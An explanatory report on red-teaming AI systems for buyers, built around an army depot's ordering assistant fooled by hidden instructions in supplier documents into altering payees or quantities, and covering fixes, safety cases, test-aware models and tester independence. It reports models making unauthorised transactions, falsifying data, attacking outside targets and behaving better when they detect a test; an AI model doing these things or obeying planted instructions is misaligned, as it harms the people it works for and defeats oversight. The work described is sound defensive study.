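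The depot next rates the failure's severity (how bad the consequences would be) and its likelihood. The testers can estimate part of the likelihood, but they need the depot to explain the consequences. A single false payment might cost £40,000, and the army might never recover the money. An order for forty pumps instead of four is expensive too, but the army at least receives the pumps. The depot therefore repairs the payee failure first, even if attacks on the quantity work more often.

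A severity scale has to suit the system. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its GPT-6 Astra model from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader plan against the interests of the people the model works for. In the company's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, and neither received any at level 4. This scale makes sense for a developer looking for signs that a model is working against its users. It would be a poor choice for the depot, because an assistant fooled by a criminal has no plan of its own and so would never reach level 4, even if the army lost a lot of money.

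### Choosing a fix

| Fix | At the depot | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer trains it to ignore instructions in suppliers' documents | New wording may still work, and the depot cannot do the training itself |
| Add a filter | Software removes text that a person could not see on the page | An attacker can put the false account in visible small print |
| Remove a permission | The assistant can no longer fill in the payee field | Hidden text can still change the part or quantity |
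| Change a human procedure | The approver phones the supplier about any new account | A busy approver may skip the call |
| Withdraw a feature | The assistant stops reading emailed quotations | Clerks have to type those orders by hand |

The contractor tries a filter first. The testers prepare 50 versions of the attack, each hiding the line in a different way. Twelve work without the filter, and one works with it. This is a large improvement, but a fraudster who sent 50 new versions over a year, each with a 2% chance of working, would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one false account in front of an approver.

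The contractor then removes the assistant's permission to write in the payee field. The form now takes the account number from the army's register of suppliers, which only finance staff can change. The assistant may still follow a hidden instruction about a bank account, but it can't change the account number on the form. An engineer can confirm this with an ordinary software test. This removes the worst consequence unless someone corrupts the register, which the army had to guard against before it had an assistant. However, new suppliers must now wait for finance staff to register them.

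Telling a model to be careful is less reliable than removing a permission. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and tested it in simulated office work full of opportunities for mistakes. The policy reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. AISI's test of unrequested attacks shows a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The rate AISI later published for completed attacks was higher, so the two reports may count different things.)

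Suppliers are also promoting limits on what agents can do. Thales' white paper *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force* recommends that the Ministry of Defence set common rules on what authority agents have, which tools they can use and when a human must approve their actions. Thales is a defence contractor and would profit from the work.

### Testing the repair

The testers resend the attacks that worked before, then write new ones using their knowledge of the repairs, since a patient attacker would eventually learn how the repairs work. They also submit 500 legitimate documents. The filter deletes the part number from nine of them because one supplier prints it in pale grey. If nobody had checked, the repair could have left vehicles without parts.

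A fix can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. With OpenAI's approval policy in place, Astra's rate of leaking data rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and its rate of disrupting services rose from zero to 0.3%. These changes may be due to chance, but a team that retested only unauthorised transactions would have missed them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then attacked it again with the company's newest automated attackers. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks.

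Test results still depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In OpenAI's own automated tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. Against 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so the figures are compatible, but a buyer who saw only the first would be too optimistic.

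### Who accepts what remains

After the repairs, the testers write 40 new attacks and revise each one up to 25 times. One attack produces a false order for the wrong quantity. The depot records this failure, the conditions it needs, the controls that reduce it and the date of the next review. It also names the official who owns the risk. Under JSP 936, that official's seniority depends on how serious the residual risk is.

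The tester should not accept the risk on the depot's behalf. A tester knows how an attack works, but not how badly the army needs the parts or how many mistakes clerks made before they had the assistant. The testing firm also won't have to answer to a commander when a vehicle sits idle. If firms could accept risks, clients would have a reason to hire the most lenient one, and a firm that had approved a system would have a reason not to find serious faults in it later.

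The project team is not a good choice either, because its members want to launch. The Alan Turing Institute recommends clear lines of accountability for national security bodies that buy AI, and stresses independent oversight of procurement decisions. Testers should be able to put any disagreement in writing, and the official who owns the risk should read it.

Acceptance needs limits. The depot's official accepts the assistant for six months and for orders under £5,000. Clerks will draft larger orders themselves.

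### How system cards and safety cases carry the evidence

The depot's system card records the tests, the version tested and the results. Such cards need updating. Six days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It later corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. An official who relies on a card should therefore note which version of it she read.

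A safety case explains why the evidence justifies using the system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The depot's case fits into five lines:

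1. With its current controls, the assistant is safe enough to draft orders under £5,000 at this depot for six months.
2. It cannot redirect a payment, because it cannot write in the payee field.
3. Attackers can rarely make it change a part or quantity, because only one of 40 new attacks did so after the repairs.
4. Approvers will stop most of the false orders that remain, because they caught 17 of 20 in a trial.
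5. The depot will retest the assistant after any change and switch it off if false orders increase.

Line 3 is the weakest premise because it holds only if future attackers do no better than these testers. Even if future attacks are similar to the tested ones, one success in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Line 4 is also doubtful because approvers who know about a trial may read more carefully than usual.

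*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of "defeaters", reasons why such an argument might fail. One defeater is a term that has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in its supporting claims. For example, if the approvers' trial included only wrong quantities, line 4 would not support a claim about wrong parts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how red-team results could support a more ambitious safety case, which covers criminals misusing a developer's model. Testers record how long they need to get each harmful request past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much time, and how much expected harm the model would add. This is more useful than a pass or fail because it relates the testers' effort to a level of risk the developer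 has agreed to tolerate. But the result depends on experts' guesses about how patient criminals are, so it can look more precise than it is.

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases rely too much on tests just before release. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design process, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case that merely confirms an earlier decision gives only "paper safety". By this standard, line 2 of the depot's case is the best because it relies on a design change.

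### When a red team finds little

The inference in line 3, that a system is safe because the red team found little, is common. It may be wrong because, for example, the testers ran out of time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had only three days with Astra. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdworkers in early exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that some kept returning to one subject because it easily produced harmful answers.

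A client can pay for a longer test and ask whether the testers were still finding new faults when they stopped. It can also measure the testers' effort, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. Their argument requires testers to be more competent on average than the attackers, which is plausible because the only attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000. At the depot, that argument may hold for a dishonest supplier, but not for a hostile intelligence service.

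Attackers also invent new methods after the test. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps its red team working after release, pays outsiders who report new attacks, and acts before the estimated risk crosses the agreed limit. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can respond within a month, a period they admit is arbitrary. This works if the defenders hear about a new attack in time, but they may not if an intelligence service saves its best attack for one crucial order.

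Model updates are easier to deal with. The depot can freeze the version it tested and list the changes that require a retest, such as a new model, new instructions, a new tool or a new kind of document. It should retest even when the supplier describes the new model as safer. For example, in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials such as passwords. Retesting resolves this objection almost completely, provided the supplier has to announce its updates.

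The test may also differ from real use. OpenAI tried to reduce the difference by replaying real coding tasks with simulated tools. When another model compared each original with Astra's replay, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI cautions that these tasks came from its own staff, so the results do not directly measure safety among outside customers.

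Staged release helps here. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before its paying users, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The depot could start with one type of vehicle and have a second person check every draft. That should reveal ordinary problems, such as a rubber stamp that the document converter misreads, but it is a weaker test of attacks. If one document in 2,000 is hostile, a pilot with 500 documents has a 78% chance of containing none, so the testers should keep submitting hostile documents of their own.

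### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained models not to take "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

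Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of tests and real conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models. The newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors. However, the researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently.

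A model may recognise a test without showing it in what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations fairly well by examining the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

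Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning effort setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

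A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting on that knowledge as separate questions. Believing it is being tested may also make a model behave worse, as when it attacks a real company because it thinks the internet is simulated. A tester who sees signs of recognition therefore knows that the result is less reliable, but not whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

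OpenAI checked for this by looking only at coding tasks in which neither Astra nor Sol had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, though Heidari and colleagues' findings suggest that some models may notice a test without mentioning it. Monitoring a model in real use is a better check because it covers the behaviour that matters, and OpenAI now does this whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools. But monitoring may detect harm only after it has started. The depot's locked payee field avoids the problem because it works whatever the model believes.

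### Whether red teaming gives false comfort

Feffer and colleagues argued early on that red teaming reassures people more than it should. They studied six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safe without protecting them much. They also saw a problem with incentives, because a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

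Six publicly reported cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Releasing a model after fixing its faults can be the right decision, but in these cases developers published so little about their repairs that outsiders often could not tell whether they had fixed the faults. Feffer and colleagues still saw some value in red teaming, because in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

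Practitioners accept part of the criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the field and respond with examples from their own operations. Those examples show that red teams find real faults, but they don't show how many faults red teams miss. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only a small part of the toolkit AI safety needs.

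Astra's release is a partial counterexample to the pattern that Feffer and colleagues found. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. But the company made that decision itself, largely because the model was so capable, and then judged its own safeguards good enough. The case therefore doesn't show that an outside tester could force a developer to wait.

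The criticism is fair when an organisation treats a red-team report as a certificate. It applies less to the depot, where the test led the contractor to remove a permission and the official to limit the assistant to small orders. The test would not have been worth paying for if the depot had planned to launch the assistant unchanged whatever the testers found.

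## How can a client judge whether a tester is independent and competent?

An official who accepts the risk of an AI system usually relies on a testing firm's account of what it tried and found. She can confirm some of that account, for example by having an engineer check that the army depot's assistant cannot write in the payee field, but she cannot easily tell whether the testers left out an awkward problem or lacked the skill to find it. To judge a firm's independence, she can ask who pays it, what else it sells, how much it needs the next contract, and who controls its report and its access to the system. Competence is harder to judge because there is no agreed certificate for AI testers.

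### What can bias a test

If the contractor that built the depot's assistant hires the testers, it may leave the document converter out of scope because it already knows the converter is weak. When the testers find that hidden text can change a quantity, the contractor may persuade them to rate the fault as minor by pointing out that a human approves every order. It may then send the depot a summary that omits the worst examples. This can happen even when the testers are honest, because they hear only the contractor's side.

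The best safeguard is for the official who owns the risk to set the scope and severity scale before the test, and to receive the report directly from the testers. The testers' fee should be the same whatever they find. The contractor could still choose a lenient firm, so the depot should approve the choice.

A tester that also builds or resells AI products has a conflict of interest. If it earns money from sales of a model that turns out to be unsuitable, it has a reason to blame the assistant's instructions instead, which it can offer to rewrite. It might also rate a fault as moderate in its own product but severe in a rival's, or stay silent about a weakness it learned of as a supplier. Separate teams can stop confidential information from passing between the two businesses, but the firm still profits from the sale. A client should therefore not let a firm test anything that the firm or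 its owner builds or sells. If too few firms have the security clearance to make this possible, the client can pay another firm to repeat part of the test.

Even a firm that sells only testing wants the client to hire it again, so it may avoid an area that could delay the launch, round down a doubtful severity rating, or mention a disagreement by phone and leave it out of the report. It may also exaggerate faults to sell a longer engagement. The client can weaken both incentives by committing to several tests in advance or by changing firms every few years, although a new firm needs time to learn the system. The client should also ask what share of the firm's revenue comes from its own contract, because a firm that gets 40% of its revenue from one client has much more to lose from an unwelcome report than one that gets 2%.

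Finally, a developer can influence the result by controlling access and publication. If it offers three days with a finished product and no logs, the testers can't examine much. They may also be unable to show how far an attack would go, which tends to keep severity ratings low. The developer can then publish only the results it likes. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need, partly because the companies they examine fear exposing commercial secrets. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted a secure environment for evaluating a model to address this. The contract should also let testers tell the client what they asked for and did not get.

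Some organisations manage conflicts of interest by disclosing them. The UK government has published the business interests of AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, and the measures he agreed to when he was appointed in June 2023, including limits on his investments. Disclosure lets others take a conflict into account, but removing the conflict requires a measure such as selling the investment.

### Faculty's several roles

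Faculty, a London consultancy, for example, has had several of these roles at once. Jolly (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that Faculty had tested models for AISI. It also resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and was developing AI for military drones.

The full article, reprinted as Rainbow Radio Online's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), adds that Faculty had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. In November 2024, AISI hired the firm to survey how people use language models for crime, and expected it to be a "significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team. Faculty was also working with the British company Hadean on identifying subjects, tracking movement and exploring autonomous drone swarms, though this work reportedly did not include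 weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones capable of lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

Government disclosures showed that Faculty had won public contracts worth at least £26.6 million. Its total sales were £32 million in the year to March 2024. A buyer would need to know what share of the firm's income came from government, but that can't be calculated from these figures because the contracts may cover several years.

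Natalie Bennett, a Green party peer, called it a "serious concern" that Faculty was winning many government AI contracts while helping AISI to test models. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, asked how Faculty kept its advice to AISI unbiased, and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there in its other work. A client can ask any tester the same questions.

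Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes", and followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines. The government had earlier defended the choice by saying that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This matters because a developer testing its rivals would have a more obvious conflict, but a firm that resells OpenAI's models can still gain from a favourable report on o1 without having built it. Faculty's spokesperson also said that it helps to "develop novel AI models" for defence partners, so the government's assurance is convincing only for general-purpose models of the kind AISI tests.

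Andrew van der Lem, the firm's head of defence, was unworried by the article and told Coulter (2025), in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*, that many people had "treated it as an advert". He said that the defence team had about 70 people, that staff could opt out of defence work, and that dozens might. This answers an ethical objection to military work but doesn't show whether the firm's tests are independent. The same interview describes a partnership in which Faculty and Mistral, a French AI developer, were to introduce each other to potential clients. A ministry choosing between Mistral and another supplier should know about that arrangement before asking Faculty to compare them.

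A buyer has to check for conflicts of interest test by test, rather than clear or reject a firm as a whole. Faculty, for example, has a contract for the Army's Asgard targeting programme. That contract would matter if the Ministry of Defence asked Faculty to assess targeting software, but defence work alone does not give the firm a stake in how well OpenAI's models perform.

On 16 March 2026 the consulting company Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and Faculty has advertised safeguard testing with Anthropic. A harsh report on Claude could now hurt Accenture's business even if Faculty earned nothing from selling Claude. But the purchase may have made Faculty more independent in one respect, because losing a testing contract matters less to part of a large group than to a small firm that had lost £4.4 million in a year.

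Overlapping roles are not evidence of a biased test. Neither the Guardian nor the critics it quoted identified a test that Faculty had softened, a severity rating it had lowered or a finding it had suppressed. This is only weak evidence that no bias occurred, because outsiders rarely see the reports. To detect bias, they would need the draft and final severity ratings, or a second firm's results on the same system with the same access. The overlap can also help a client, since people who build AI systems often know where those systems fail.

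Readers of the Guardian's article had to make a similar judgement about the newspaper. The newspaper disclosed that its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in a fund that holds a minority stake in Faculty, but the article was still critical of the company.

### What a certificate would have to prove

Even if a firm is independent, the client still needs to know whether its staff are competent. There are courses and certificates in AI governance, ethics and auditing, but the UK government's roadmap warns that their quality is hard to establish. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks the competence of certifiers and test laboratories. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. A tester can therefore have a certificate and specialist software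 but still be unable to break into the client's system.

The government considered three ways to improve quality:

- Certify or register individuals who have the right skills.
- Certify a process, such as a particular way of testing for bias.
- Accredit whole firms as competent to do certain kinds of work.

It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was not ready for the others. Certifying a process could wrongly suggest that experts agree on the best method, and would make the method slower to change. This is a serious drawback in red teaming, where a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a survey in which certification under one scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost.

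Certifying individuals has a weakness too. A good red team combines several people's skills, and the person with the certificate may not do the work. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand law, risk and the client's sector as well as the technology, and that firms mostly train them in-house. An exam on those subjects would be weak evidence that someone can write a hidden instruction that gets past a filter. A practical exam could test that skill, but it would need new systems to attack every year.

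Progress on professional standards has been slow. The government announced a consortium in September 2025 to develop the AI assurance profession, and *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reported its launch the following June. At the launch, the field still had no agreed framework of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different roles need, and list the information testers need from clients. A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK leads the consortium's industry group, so companies that sell assurance will help to decide what counts as good assurance. They know the work, but they also have an interest in standards that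 their own staff can meet.

UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate would show that a testing firm manages its AI work in an orderly way, but the firm could still miss the weakness that matters to its client.

Until a better certificate exists, a client can ask a tester for a redacted report from a similar job and the names of the people who will do the testing. It can also plant a few known weaknesses in a copy of its system and see how many the tester finds.

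For an important system, a client can hire two teams and compare their results. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a depot's AI assistant, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10 faults, or 60%. If those 10 are typical, the first team found about 60% of all the faults, so its 12 imply a total of about 20. The teams found 16 different faults between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. That estimate is too low if both teams used the same public list of attacks, because they would then find the same easy faults and miss the same difficult ones.

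### Laws and pledges on outside auditors

American states have begun to write rules for AI auditors, while the federal government has relied on a voluntary pledge.

| Measure | Legal force | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, July 2026 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of the largest AI developers | Developers can redact the public report and the state's copy |
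| California, September 2026 | Law, but audits remain voluntary | A register of AI auditors and a framework for outside assessments | Whether a registered auditor is good at attacking systems |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | An outside auditor or evaluator at each company that signed | Who qualifies, and whether anyone outside the company sees the results |

Illinois passed the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement covers the companies that build the most advanced models, but not a contractor that builds an assistant on top of one.

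The law addresses several threats to independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the results. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. It must also get access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Its report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and be signed by the lead auditor. A ministry could copy most of these terms into its own contracts now.

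The Act's definitions do not include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would prevent Faculty from auditing Anthropic. The audit clause also does not require developers to change auditors, so a firm could still be lenient with a developer to keep a yearly contract.

The developer also keeps considerable control over disclosure. It must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but it may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so readers should know something is missing.

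The audit is narrower than a red-team exercise. Auditors check whether a developer has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. If it tolerates a high level of danger, the developer could comply fully and still release a risky model. Penalties are also small relative to revenue, since the maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any developer that the audit duty covers.

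Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify as AI safety auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. It advises developers to start looking early. A shortage would make it easier for qualified auditors to refuse unreasonable terms, but it would also make them harder to replace if they did poor work.

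California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, one sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, called the laws a "first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also welcomed them, but would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

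Earlier versions of the registration bill suggest how the register may work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes minimum standards for audits that state law requires. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of the March 2026 text, lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a process for reporting misconduct. If the final law kept these provisions, a buyer could check whether a firm had enrolled and could report misconduct. Enrolment would not show that the firm could find a difficult fault.

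Other governments are considering stronger checks on auditors. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the US government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar scheme. Auditors who could lose their licence would have a reason to resist pressure from the companies that pay them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

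*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's wording on auditors, who are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". The wording does not explain what makes an auditor independent, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even so, a board that receives a critical written report will find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

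Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group that is often critical of the industry, thinks the public should not have to rely on companies' own accounts. In the institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, she says companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. An outside auditor would reduce that conflict, but by less if the company could choose the auditor, limit the auditor's access and keep the report private.

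### Questions for a buyer

These questions suit a ministry, a bank or an energy company, and the buyer should get written answers before signing a contract.

- Who chose the targets and the severity scale, and does any payment depend on the results? This deals with pressure from whoever is paying.
- What do you and your parent company build, resell or promote, and does any of it compete with or depend on the system under test? This would have brought up Faculty's resale of OpenAI's models and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic.
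- How much of your income comes from us and from the system's developer, and what other work are you seeking from either? This shows how much the firm needs the next contract.
- What access did you ask for and not get, and who can edit or withhold your report? This reveals how much control the developer has.
- Which people will do the work, and what serious faults have they found in similar systems? This matters because there is no agreed certificate to rely on.
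- What did the body that certified or registered you actually check? A certificate for good management and a place on a register are not evidence of skill at attacking AI systems.
- May we plant faults in the test copy, or have another firm repeat part of your work? This checks skill directly, and may also expose bias that the other answers have missed.
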